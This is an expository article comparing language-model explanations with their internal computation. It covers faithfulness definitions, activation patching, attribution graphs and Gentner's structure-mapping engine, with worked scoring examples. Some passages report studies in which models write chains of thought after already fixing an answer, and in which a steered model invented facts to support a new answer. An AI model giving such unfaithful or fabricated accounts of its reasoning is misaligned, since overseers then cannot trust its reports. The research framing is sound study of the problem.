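# Structural correspondence between a language model's explanation and its internal computation

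## Explanations, computations and what faithful means

Large language models can answer questions and, when asked, explain how they reached the answer. They generate both the answer and the explanation one token at a time, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer. Interpretability researchers have built tools that trace parts of this computation, so they can now compare a model's explanation with a partial record of its reasoning, at least in small cases.

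*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, that Pythagoras's theorem gives 25 + 144 = 169, that the third side is 13 cm, and that the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. Every line is correct geometry. For the lines to be an accurate report of the model's computation as well, the model must presumably have one internal representation of the third side and another of the perimeter, and use the first to compute the second. A model that had memorised the answer for this well-known triangle could write the same lines without doing any of this.

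The demand becomes harder to state when we ask how many internal parts may correspond to one written step, or whether unmatched parts spoil the match. Structure-mapping theory, the leading psychological account of analogy, has rules for this kind of matching. To apply them, we need some idea of what the model computes and a definition of "right as a report".

### What a language model computes

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The lists then go through a stack of layers. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a shared channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. A second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each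 position separately. Leaving out a normalisation step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. After the last layer the model converts the state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. That trip from input to probabilities is one forward pass. Since every component adds its output to the stream, researchers can split the final state into contributions from each component, and most tracing methods lean on this.

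To write a paragraph, a language model runs hundreds of times, each time picking one token and appending it to the input. Later passes get information from earlier ones through the words already written and through the internal states at earlier positions, which attention can read. A human reader sees only the words. Most current methods trace the computation behind a single token, but an explanation of even modest length spans many. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes behaviour that unfolds over many tokens as still hard to trace.

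### Chain of thought and self-explanation

A language model can write out its reasoning before or after it answers. In chain of thought, the reasoning comes first. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes this as two draws from a model $M$. The model first draws a chain $c \sim M(\cdot \mid x)$ from the prompt $x$, then draws the answer $\hat{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid x, c)$ from the prompt and the chain. The chain is an input to the answer, so it can be one of its causes. In a self-explanation, the model usually draws the answer $\hat{y} \sim M(\cdot \mid x)$ first, then an explanation $e \sim M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y})$, which can only report on an answer that already exists. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that the explanation may not even draw on the same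 parts of the network as the answer.

The notation shows that a chain can contribute to the answer, but whether it does can vary within one chain. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains off after each sentence, made the model answer at that point and recorded its confidence. They kept only traces in which the chain had clearly helped. Confidence tended to jump at one sentence, the commitment boundary, and to stay high afterwards. Gemma-4-26B often reached that sentence within the first 13–23% of the chain, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%.

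Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. They call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that these steps have little or no effect on the answer. "Little" seems safer than "no", because the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs when half of the later numbers were changed.

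Some chains of thought seem to be written after the model has already reached its answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes simple linear probes that read the final answer from a model's activations before the chain began. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction made the model change its answer, and the chain that followed sometimes invented facts to support the new one. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes such rationalisation from "CoT-as-computation", in which the model uses the chain to work out its answer. It warns that even this kind of chain may leave out much of the computation that mattered.

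### Faithfulness and its neighbours

The usual definition of faithfulness goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the term "faithful interpretability" to 1985, and they insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

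Human raters cannot test for faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

Plausibility and faithfulness can diverge when measured. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compares explanations of non-English inputs written in the input's own language with explanations written in English. Accuracy differed by no more than 0.01 for any language and model. But on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B's English explanations were more plausible while pointing to words that the model relied on less. This trade-off did not hold for Chinese, where English explanations were both less plausible and less faithful.

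Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has given a faithful explanation, which is very useful for finding errors. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out scoring explanations against human-written right answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* instead counts sound reasoning as one condition of faithfulness, alongside causal relevance and completeness. Under that definition, an accurate report of a mistake is unfaithful, which seems a poor fit for comparing text with computation. One of the paper's examples shows why correctness and faithfulness are easy to confuse. A model writes that a triangle's hypotenuse is 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next line without comment. The line with 16 is both a mathematical error and an inaccurate report, since anyone following the written steps would have reached a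 different total.

Finally, completeness is how much of the relevant process the explanation covers. An explanation can be accurate in everything it states and still omit a factor that mattered. Zaman and Srivastava use this distinction to defend chain of thought.

Some researchers define faithfulness without looking inside the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. This definition is easy to test and covers much of what people want explanations for. Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests using only inputs and outputs measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

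Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the older work assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, and this assumption underlies the dispute. If it held, good prediction would be enough to show that an explanation is faithful, but it probably does not hold. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that models with identical behaviour may use very different computations, such as a robust rule in one and a brittle shortcut in another. An explanation describing the rule would predict both models equally well on the inputs where they agree, but it would be false of the model that uses the shortcut.

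There is no direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes every available test as a proxy with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg expected strict faithfulness to be unattainable because any explanation simplifies, and they called for a graded notion instead of a binary one.

### Drawing the internal graph

To compare an explanation with a computation, researchers need to represent the computation as parts and connections. They usually use a graph whose nodes are components of the model and whose arrows are causal influences between them.

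Single neurons make poor nodes because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often use features instead. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations, commonly a direction in activation space, that tracks a concept. Strengthening or suppressing it changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

The simplest way to test whether a component matters is ablation, which sets the component's activation to zero or to its average value and checks whether the output changes. Ablation doesn't show why the component matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". An ablated component might have mattered because it handled the landmark, because it handled English, or because it registered that the sentence was about a place. Activation patching separates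 these possibilities. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark, because the prompts are otherwise the same. Path patching does the same to a single connection between two components, so it gives evidence about connections as well as components.

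Patching can miss components that matter. Suppose that component C fires if either A or B does. Corrupting only one of them changes nothing, because the other still activates C, so neither appears to matter. Restoring either one in a corrupted run reveals its effect. If C instead needs both A and B, corrupting either one reveals its effect, but restoring one at a time does not. Real models contain backup components that behave somewhat like the either-or case. The results also depend on the choice of corruption and output measure. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that varying these could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

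An attribution graph offers much finer detail, for one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a replacement for the model's MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder, which reproduces their outputs using features of which only a few are active at once. The replacement is imperfect. On an 18-layer model, the largest version gave the same top next token on half of the test prompts. For the prompt under study they therefore add correction terms that absorb the remaining error, and they hold the attention patterns fixed at the values of the original run. The patched-up replacement now gives exactly the original output, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes linear. (The graph then has nothing to tell about why attention went where it did.)

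The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly a unit of its activity pushes on the target. With made-up numbers, a source at activation 3 with an effective weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The contributions into a feature add up to its total input. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the main arrows run from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each initial in its place, and from there to the output.

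Different mechanisms can produce identical outputs, so Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by suppressing features in the original model. The influence that the graphs assigned to pairs of features correlated at 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good evidence that the graphs capture something real about the model, but many individual arrows could still be inaccurate.

A finished graph also depends on the researchers' decisions. Raw graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them. For one acronym prompt, changing the pruning threshold cut the graph from 236 nodes to 27 and lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58. Researchers then group similar features into "supernodes" by hand, because no automatic method did this well enough. The number of steps a graph shows also depends partly on the type of replacement they choose. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:",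 transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while a cross-layer transcoder collapsed that path into features at the first layer.

### Drawing the explanation graph

The explanation must also be represented as a graph, with the stated factors or steps as nodes and the stated dependences as arrows. In the triangle example, "the third side is 13" depends on "its square is 169", and the perimeter depends on the third side and the two given lengths.

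People can draw such a graph by hand, but for large numbers of texts researchers usually use another language model. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts the model to list the facts and earlier conclusions that each step uses directly, give a confidence for each, and leave out any link below 0.3. Applied to the triangle, this prompt would keep all six numbered steps as nodes. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) is stricter and does not allow substitution or arithmetic to form separate nodes, so the line 25 + 144 = 169 would be merged into a neighbouring node. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) also excludes raw equations but rewrites their results as sentences, so its graph would include the 169.

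*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) builds a graph from the wording of the explanation. A program cuts the text at markers such as "Therefore", "However" and "Finally" and merges fragments shorter than 100 characters. A language model then goes through every pair of steps in order and assigns a type of dependence and a strength from 0 to 10. For one model's traces, the cuts agreed with those of a second parser 91.5% of the time. This supports the placement of the cuts, but two parsers can agree on boundaries that have no counterpart in the computation. The triangle solution shows a limit of this kind of rule, because its only such marker is the "Therefore" that opens a short closing sentence. If the program used only those three markers, it would cut there and then merge the short fragment back, leaving a single node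 and no arrows.

So the same six lines can become a graph of six steps, a smaller graph, or a single node before anyone has looked inside the model. The arrows are also hard to compare, because there is no rule for converting between a strength of 7 out of 10, assigned by a language model reading prose, and an attribution weight of 1.5.

One response is to build both graphs by the same rule. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this with CIE-Scorer, which gives each written sentence one node in the explanation graph and one in the internal graph, then connects the nodes in both graphs the same way. Differences between the graphs should then reflect the reasoning rather than how the graphs were built. However, because the method uses the text to divide the internal graph into steps, a step that the model computed but didn't write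 down has no node of its own.

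## How structure-mapping theory scores a match

People can compare structures whose parts look nothing alike. For example, they readily think of an electron as going round the nucleus the way a planet goes round the sun, though an electron does not resemble a planet. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that people do this by matching the relations between objects and mostly ignoring what the objects are like. She and two computer scientists later turned the theory into a program, the structure-mapping engine. It takes two descriptions written as logical statements, works out which parts correspond, and scores the result.

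### Relations and attributes

Gentner argued that the quality of an analogy depends on the relations its two sides share, not on how many features they share. Counting shared features works fairly well for ordinary similarity, but it fails for "a battery is like a reservoir". That analogy works because both store potential energy and release it to provide power. Batteries and reservoirs may also both tend to be cylindrical, but this doesn't strengthen the analogy, and a difference in shape wouldn't weaken it. Similarly, the number 3 presumably has more features in common with 2 than with 200, but 3:6::2:4 is no better an analogy than 3:6::200:400, because all that matters is that the second number in each pair is twice the first.

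Gentner describes a situation as a set of objects and predicates. An object can be anything that functions as a whole at the chosen level of description, such as a rabbit, a rabbit's ear or a herd of rabbits. Predicates are either attributes, which take one argument, as in YELLOW(sun), or relations, which take two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A first-order relation holds between objects, while a higher-order relation has at least one other relation among its arguments. For example, CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun)] is a second-order relation because its arguments are first-order relations.

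The line between attributes and relations can be unclear. LARGE(sun) could be an implicit comparison between the sun and a typical star, which would make it a relation. Gentner counts it as an attribute because the typical star is not part of the situation being represented. LARGER-THAN(sun, planet) is a relation because the sun and the planet are both part of it. Logic alone would allow many other representations, but Gentner's are meant to show how a person construes the situation.

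An analogy carries knowledge from a familiar situation, the base, to the one it is meant to explain, the target. Gentner's rules are to discard attributes, try to keep relations, and choose among the relations by systematicity, which is a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. In the atom analogy, people carry over MORE-MASSIVE-THAN(sun, planet) but leave HOTTER-THAN(sun, planet) behind, although the two statements have the same form. The difference is that mass is tied to attraction, distance and motion:

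$$F = \frac{G\,m_p m_s}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s,$$

where $F$ is the gravitational force, $G$ the gravitational constant, $R$ the distance between planet and sun, and $m$ and $a$ the mass and acceleration of each. If the attraction weakens, the distance grows. If the planet becomes the heavier body, the sun has to revolve around it. Temperature appears nowhere in these equations, so HOTTER-THAN is an isolated fact. The atom obeys equations of the same form, with electric charges in place of the masses in the force law.

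None of these rules is specific to physics or to causes. Suppose someone explains heat escaping from a house by comparing it to water, and the listener knows that a vessel can have a lid on top and that a punctured vessel leaks. The leak is more useful to carry over. A special rule favouring causal knowledge would select it, but Gentner did not want to limit analogy to causes. The preference for connected systems selects it anyway, because a causal statement usually contains other statements and so is more deeply nested than a plain description of a lid.

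The same distinctions separate analogy from other comparisons:

| Comparison | Shared attributes | Shared relations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | Many | Many | Another solar system is like ours |
| Analogy | Few | Many | The atom is like the solar system |
| Mere appearance | Many | Few | A sunflower looks like the sun |
| Anomaly | Few | Few | Coffee is like the solar system |

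These categories lie on a continuum. An analogy becomes closer to a literal similarity as the objects also share more attributes. Gentner considers the explanatory power of mere-appearance matches "sharply limited", though they can be appealing, because knowing that a sunflower is round and yellow doesn't help explain how the sun works.

### The constraints on a match

Gentner noted in a footnote to the 1983 theory that most explanatory analogies pair each object with exactly one other, but that there are exceptions. The program that followed is stricter and allows no exceptions. *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) gives the constraints in their current form.

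The one-to-one constraint requires each item in the base to correspond to at most one item in the target, and vice versa, so some items may have no counterpart. Parallel connectivity requires that if two statements correspond, their arguments also correspond, in the same roles. Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate both constraints with a pair of sentences: "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." If the two chases correspond, then so do the two chasers and the two animals being chased, which matches Fido with Fluffy and Fluffy with Squeaky. The one-to-one constraint then prevents Fluffy in the first sentence from also corresponding to Fluffy in the second, even though the names are identical.

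Both constraints keep inferences well defined. If water corresponded to heat and also to coffee, every fact about water would translate into two different claims about the target, and the analogy would give no reason to choose between them.

Tiered identicality restricts which predicates can match. By default, a relation matches only the same relation, so CAUSE matches only CAUSE. A function picks out a value or dimension of an object, such as PRESSURE(beaker), and two different functions, such as pressure and temperature, can match if this lets a larger structure match. Some tasks also allow different relations to match if the surrounding structure suggests it and the relations pass a further test, usually minimal ascension, which requires them to share a close superordinate. For example, "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" use different verbs, but both describe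 a pursuit.

Without such a constraint, any two structures with the same shape would match, even if the result made little sense. Gentner also insisted on identity because, if predicates only had to be similar, the theory would have to explain what makes them similar, presumably in terms of their components, and then what makes the components similar. She stops this regress by assuming that similar predicates have some identical components.

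Systematicity is the only one of the four that ranks legal matches instead of ruling matches out. A match between two isolated facts is legal, but a match between connected systems is better, especially if higher-order relations hold the systems together. (Some rival models treat the other constraints as preferences too, so that enough pressure from elsewhere can override them.)

### How the engine builds a match

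Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, take the program through an analogy between water flow and heat flow. In the base, a pipe connects a beaker of water to a vial. In the target, a metal bar connects warm coffee to an ice cube. The program receives these statements:

```
Water (base)
  CAUSE( GREATER(PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)),
         FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) )
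  GREATER(DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial))
  LIQUID(water)
  FLAT-TOP(water)

Heat (target)
  GREATER(TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube))
  FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar)
  LIQUID(coffee)
  FLAT-TOP(coffee)
```

The heat description contains a temperature difference and a flow, but no statement that one causes the other. Both descriptions also contain facts unrelated to flow.

The program first proposes local matches by pairing statements that have the same predicate, then pairing their arguments. Since GREATER appears in both descriptions, the pressure comparison can match the temperature comparison. That match suggests pairing PRESSURE(beaker) with TEMPERATURE(coffee), which in turn suggests pairing the beaker with the coffee. The diameter comparison can match the temperature comparison just as well. Proposals may contradict each other at this stage. For example, matching the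 FLOW statements pairs water with heat, while matching the LIQUID statements pairs water with coffee. The base has 14 items and the target has 10, counting objects and nested expressions, so there are 140 conceivable pairs, of which the program proposes only 14.

The program then checks the matches for consistency, removing any match between statements whose arguments cannot match. It also records which of the remaining matches exclude each other, and passes these conflicts up to the statements that depend on those matches. For example, the FLOW match depends on pairing water with heat, so it conflicts with the LIQUID match, which depends on pairing water with coffee.

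The program then gathers the surviving matches into small consistent clusters, which later papers call kernels. Each consists of a top-level match and everything beneath it. The example has five, whose top-level matches are the pressure comparison, the diameter comparison, the flow, LIQUID and FLAT-TOP.

Finally, the program merges compatible clusters. The 1989 version first combined clusters that belong to the same structure in the base. In this example, it merged the pressure and flow clusters because CAUSE connects them on the water side. It then formed every other consistent combination that could not be made larger. The result was three interpretations. One maps pressure to temperature and water flow to heat flow, another maps diameter to temperature, and the third maps water to coffee because both are flat-topped liquids. The flow cluster was also compatible with the diameter cluster,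 but the program had already merged it with the pressure cluster. The CAUSE statement therefore affected the outcome even though it had no match in the target.

### Adding up the score

To choose among the interpretations, the program gives each local match a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values in each interpretation. Falkenhainer and colleagues list the rules. Two statements with the same relation or attribute get 0.5, arguments that could match add evidence of 0.4, and an equal depth of nesting adds evidence of 0.3. Functions get no credit for depth. The program combines several pieces of evidence $w_1, w_2, \dots$ by the formula

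$$s = 1 - (1-w_1)(1-w_2)\cdots,$$

so each new piece closes part of the remaining gap to 1. The FLOW match has all three kinds of evidence and gets $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.79$.

Every match then passes 80% of its value down to the matches between its arguments, where it counts as one more piece of evidence. This is how the program implements systematicity. A pair of objects at the bottom of a large matching structure collects credit from everything above it. For the winning interpretation, the calculation runs as follows:

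| Match | Evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| GREATER (pressure) ↔ GREATER (temperature) | 0.5 same relation; 0.3 same depth | 0.650 |
| PRESSURE(beaker) ↔ TEMPERATURE(coffee) | 0.4 arguments; 0.52 from GREATER | 0.712 |
| PRESSURE(vial) ↔ TEMPERATURE(ice cube) | 0.4 arguments; 0.52 from GREATER | 0.712 |
| FLOW ↔ FLOW | 0.5 same relation; 0.4 arguments; 0.3 same depth | 0.790 |
| beaker ↔ coffee | 0.632 from FLOW; 0.570 from pressure; 0.570 from diameter | 0.932 |
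| vial ↔ ice cube | 0.632 from FLOW; 0.570 from pressure; 0.570 from diameter | 0.932 |
| water ↔ heat | 0.632 from FLOW | 0.632 |
| pipe ↔ bar | 0.632 from FLOW | 0.632 |
| Total | | 5.99 |

The GREATER match gets no credit for its arguments, apparently because PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE are different functions. The diameter interpretation scores 3.94 and the one that maps water to coffee scores 2.44, so the program picks the interpretation that makes physical sense.

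In the table, the score for the beaker and the coffee includes support from the diameter match, which belongs to a rival interpretation. This happens because the program gives each local match a single value, which counts support from every proposed match above it, whichever interpretation that match belongs to. Without the support from the diameter match, the pair would score 0.842 instead of 0.932. The effect is small here, but it means that an interpretation's score depends partly on matches outside it.

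If the program didn't pass credit down, the winning interpretation would still score highest, at 2.24, but the diameter interpretation would fall to 1.45, below the 1.58 of the surface match between water and coffee. The program ranks a shared comparison of sizes above two shared attributes only because the matches beneath the comparison receive credit from it.

Adding the missing CAUSE statement to the heat description shows the effect of a higher-order relation. If the match between the two CAUSE statements starts at 0.79, as FLOW did, it passes 0.632 to each of its arguments. This raises GREATER from 0.650 to 0.871 and FLOW from 0.790 to 0.923, and the increase continues down to the objects. The total score rises from 5.99 to 7.62. The new match adds 0.79 of this increase, and higher scores for the existing matches add the other 0.84.

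These numbers are a limited measure of quality. Structure-mapping theory determines which matches are legal but not the weights, and Falkenhainer and colleagues had not done a sensitivity analysis on them. The 1989 score also doesn't adjust for the size of the descriptions. It can rank several bases against one target, or several targets against one base, but it can't compare two analogies that share neither a base nor a target, so a total of 5.99 is neither high nor low on its own.

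### Candidate inferences

The water description contains a CAUSE statement that the heat description lacks. Both of the statement's arguments have partners in the winning interpretation, so the program can substitute those partners to infer that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. Falkenhainer and colleagues call this a candidate inference. To qualify, a base statement must have no partner, but at least some of its parts must have one. The fact that the beaker is wider than the vial does not qualify because its expressions are not connected to the structure matched in the winning interpretation. The program therefore does not conclude that the coffee is wider than the ice cube.

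Sometimes an inference involves an object with no counterpart. If the heat description had no FLOW statement, nothing would correspond to the water or the pipe. The program would still infer a flow and fill the gaps with hypothetical objects, read as "something like water" and "something like a pipe". According to Forbus and colleagues, people historically took the same step when they used the analogy between heat and water to conjecture a heat substance, caloric.

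Caloric also shows that a good match can produce a false inference. The program has no knowledge of physics, and its inferences are surmises that something else has to check. Gentner defends separating matching from checking by comparing analogy to grammar. We can parse "Man bites dog" without finding it plausible, and we should also be able to understand an analogy before deciding whether to believe it. If plausibility controlled the matching, an analogy could hardly tell us anything new. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) lists three checks. The interpretation and its inferences must be structurally consistent, the inferences must not contradict what is known about the target, and they should be relevant to the reasoner's goal, if there is one.

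A higher score can also come with fewer inferences, because the score measures what the two descriptions already share, while an inference fills in something one of them lacks. Adding the CAUSE statement to the heat description raises the score to 7.62 but leaves nothing to infer.

### What had changed by 2017

The biggest change was in how the program merges kernels. In the worst case, the number of combinations the 1989 program had to consider grew factorially with the size of the descriptions. The version in Forbus and colleagues merges greedily instead. As before, it first merges kernels that share a structure in the base. It then starts with the highest-scoring kernel, adds the next-best one that is consistent with it, and continues until nothing else fits. It keeps at most three interpretations, and by default drops any that score more than 20% below the best. Applied to the 1989 scores,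 that cut-off would leave only the pressure interpretation.

A greedy method can miss the best answer. An early version found the same best interpretation as the full search in 52 of the 56 analogies for which the full search was feasible. The four failures involved many large kernels that excluded each other, so one bad early choice led to a worse interpretation. In principle, one large kernel could also block many small, compatible kernels that would have scored higher together, though Forbus and colleagues had not seen this in natural descriptions.

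The older program also had separate rules for analogy, literal similarity and mere appearance, and the user had to choose between them in advance. People don't know what kind of comparison they are making before they make it. The newer version always tries to match both attributes and relations, and the matches it finds determine the type of comparison. Relational matches still tend to win because they form larger structures.

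Candidate inferences now have two scores, support and extrapolation. Support measures how much matched structure an inference rests on. Extrapolation is the share of the inference's total score that comes from material outside the match. More support is always better, but the right amount of extrapolation depends on the purpose. Someone may want inferences that go far beyond the match when brainstorming, but probably not when comparing two familiar cases.

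The other additions help with large descriptions. The program can extend a match as new information arrives. A task can require or forbid particular correspondences, as when a textbook tells students that water flow stands for electric current. Very common predicates, such as AND and the equals sign, can no longer start a match by themselves, but they can join one that other relations have started. Without this rule, the number of proposed local matches in a set of thermodynamics problems would have grown by 183% on average, mostly because every equation can match every other equation.

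### Who writes the descriptions?

In 1992, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that programs of this kind skip the hard part, because a person has already decided what to write down about the two situations. *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, 1998) quotes their complaint about small representations with "the relevant information selected and ready for immediate use". Chalmers, French and Hofstadter thought that building a representation could not be separated from using it, even in principle, and they expected hand-coded representations to prove a dead end.

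Their preferred alternative was Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter that solves analogies between strings of letters. Copycat starts from a sparse description and gradually builds up the rest, so its final description of a string depends on the other strings in the comparison. A decade later, *The computational modeling of analogy making* (2002) listed the usual steps of recognising a source, mapping it, transferring information and learning from the result, and reported the critics' suggestion that a model also needs to build representations dynamically, with its sub-processes interacting in parallel.

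The score in the water example depends heavily on how the descriptions are worded. Both use the predicate FLOW, with four arguments in the same order. If the heat description instead used CONDUCTS(bar, heat, coffee, ice cube), which is at least as natural for a metal bar, the FLOW match would be lost under strict identicality, along with the links from water to heat and from pipe to bar. The pressure and diameter interpretations would then tie at 3.70, so the score would not favor the right one.

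Falkenhainer and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They noted that a story might be stored in memory simply as a Greek myth, as melting wax causing Icarus to fall, or in much finer detail, and that no analogy will be found unless the two descriptions overlap in level of detail. Describing one problem with a more systematic structure also cut the running time from 53 minutes to 34 seconds.

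In their 1998 reply, Forbus and colleagues make three points about representations. The program's inputs usually contain irrelevant and misleading facts, such as the diameters and flat tops in the water example, so the program still has to select the relevant ones. Some of the inputs are very large, certainly compared with Copycat's. In several projects, other programs produced many of the descriptions.

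They also argue that the processes that build descriptions alternate with the processes that use them, and that researchers can still study each one separately. They reject both a strict sequence, with perception first and matching second, and a single indivisible process. Their example is PHINEAS, a program that learns physical theories by analogy. PHINEAS had no theory of heat and was given the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water. It searched for a behaviour it could already explain and found liquid flowing until two pressures were equal. The structure-mapping engine matched the two behaviours. PHINEAS then used the correspondences to propose a new process for heat, and worked out details that the first match had left open, such as what plays the part of the liquid.

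PHINEAS is a good answer to the claim of inseparability, since a self-contained matcher was useful inside a system that also built representations. The first point about representations is weaker, because a person who writes a description by hand can choose distractors that are easy to rule out. In their 2017 paper, Forbus and colleagues treat this as a serious problem, which they call tailorability because modellers may, often without realising it, choose representations that make the simulation produce the results they want. They think the best remedy is to use descriptions that someone or something else has generated.

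By then they could point to five projects that did this to varying degrees. The descriptions came from a sketch-understanding program, a problem-solving system, the Educational Testing Service and a language-processing system, and they averaged between 16 and 89 relations, depending on the task. Gentner and Forbus report that over the past two decades the engine has worked mostly on descriptions that other systems computed. For the project on moral decisions, however, people still had to rewrite the stories in simplified English so that the language system could read them.

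Automatic encoding makes it harder to adjust a description until it produces the desired match, which was the more damaging part of the 1992 criticism. But the result still depends on the encoding. Someone must decide whether the encoder's vocabulary has one predicate or two for flowing and conducting. As long as relations must match in kind, that decision can determine which correspondences the engine is able to find.

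## Experiments on how people match relational structure

Psychologists have tested the constraints of structure-mapping theory in experiments on people. The evidence for systematicity is fairly strong. The evidence for one-to-one matching is more complicated, because people will list several partners for one thing but seem to keep those partners separate when they reason.

### Which facts people carry over

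*Systematicity as a Selection Constraint in Analogical Mapping* (Clement and Gentner, 1991) tested systematicity with invented subject matter, so that facts could match equally well but have different connections. One passage described the Tams, creatures that live on rock and grind minerals out of it with their underbellies. Tams sometimes stop using their underbellies because they have used up the minerals in one spot and have to move. Their underbellies also can't work on a new rock because they are adapted to the old one.

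A second passage described robots that gather data with probes. The robots sometimes stop using their probes, and they can't use them on a new planet. Both facts matched facts in the first passage, but only one had a matching cause. In one version, the robots stop because they have run out of data in one place, and they can't move to a new planet because their delicate probes wouldn't survive the flight. In the other version, they stop because their computers overheat, and they can't move because their probes have adapted to one planet. Different students read different versions, so a preference for one of the facts itself could not explain the results.

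In the first experiment, 24 students read both passages of four such analogies. They rated from 1 to 7 how well each fact supported the analogy, then chose the better one. A control group of 24 read only the second passages and judged how important each fact was. In the second experiment, both facts were left out of the second passage, and 32 students said what the analogy predicted. In the third, 48 students did the same with three analogies after memorising the first passage.

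| Experiment | Mean rating with the analogy (shared cause / other) | Mean rating by controls (shared cause / other) | Chose the shared-cause fact (analogy / controls) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judging matches | 6.28 / 4.88 | 5.22 / 5.31 | 79% / 50% |
| 2. Predicting | 6.03 / 4.41 | 4.33 / 5.22 | 73% / 45% |
| 3. Predicting from memory | 5.83 / 4.89 | 4.31 / 5.39 | 63% / 33% |

The best evidence is probably what students predicted before they saw any options. In the second experiment, 53% of their predictions were the fact with the shared cause and 12% were the other fact. Controls predicted each one 12% of the time. In the third experiment the figures were 53% and 22%, but students predicted the two facts equally often for one of the three analogies. People can't match a causal structure that they have misremembered, and 42% of students had made an error on a test of that analogy's first passage,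 nearly always about the cause of one of the two facts.

Clement and Gentner didn't test whether any matching fact would have had the same effect, even without a causal link. They doubt that adding an unrelated match, such as a remark that eggplants come in many varieties, would have changed anyone's choice. They point to the first experiment, where students cited the similar cause in their written reasons for 56 of the 76 shared-cause choices. This is helpful but not conclusive, because these reasons are themselves self-explanations that the students gave after choosing.

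### When lookalikes swap roles

The Tams and the robots don't look alike, so appearance was unlikely to lead the students to a wrong match. Gentner and Toupin (1985) put appearance in conflict with role in *Systematicity and Surface Similarity in the Development of Analogy*. They had 72 children act out stories with toy animals, then repeat them with new animals. Half of the children were roughly four to seven years old, and half were eight to ten.

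Suppose the first story had a chipmunk as the hero, a robin as his friend and a horse as the villain. In the easy condition, a squirrel, a bluebird and a zebra played the roles of the animals they resembled. In the middle condition, the new animals resembled none of the old ones. In the hard condition, known as cross-mapping, the similar animals returned in different roles, so the zebra was the hero, the squirrel his friend and the bluebird the villain. The experimenter read out the opening lines with the new names, which established the role each animal played.

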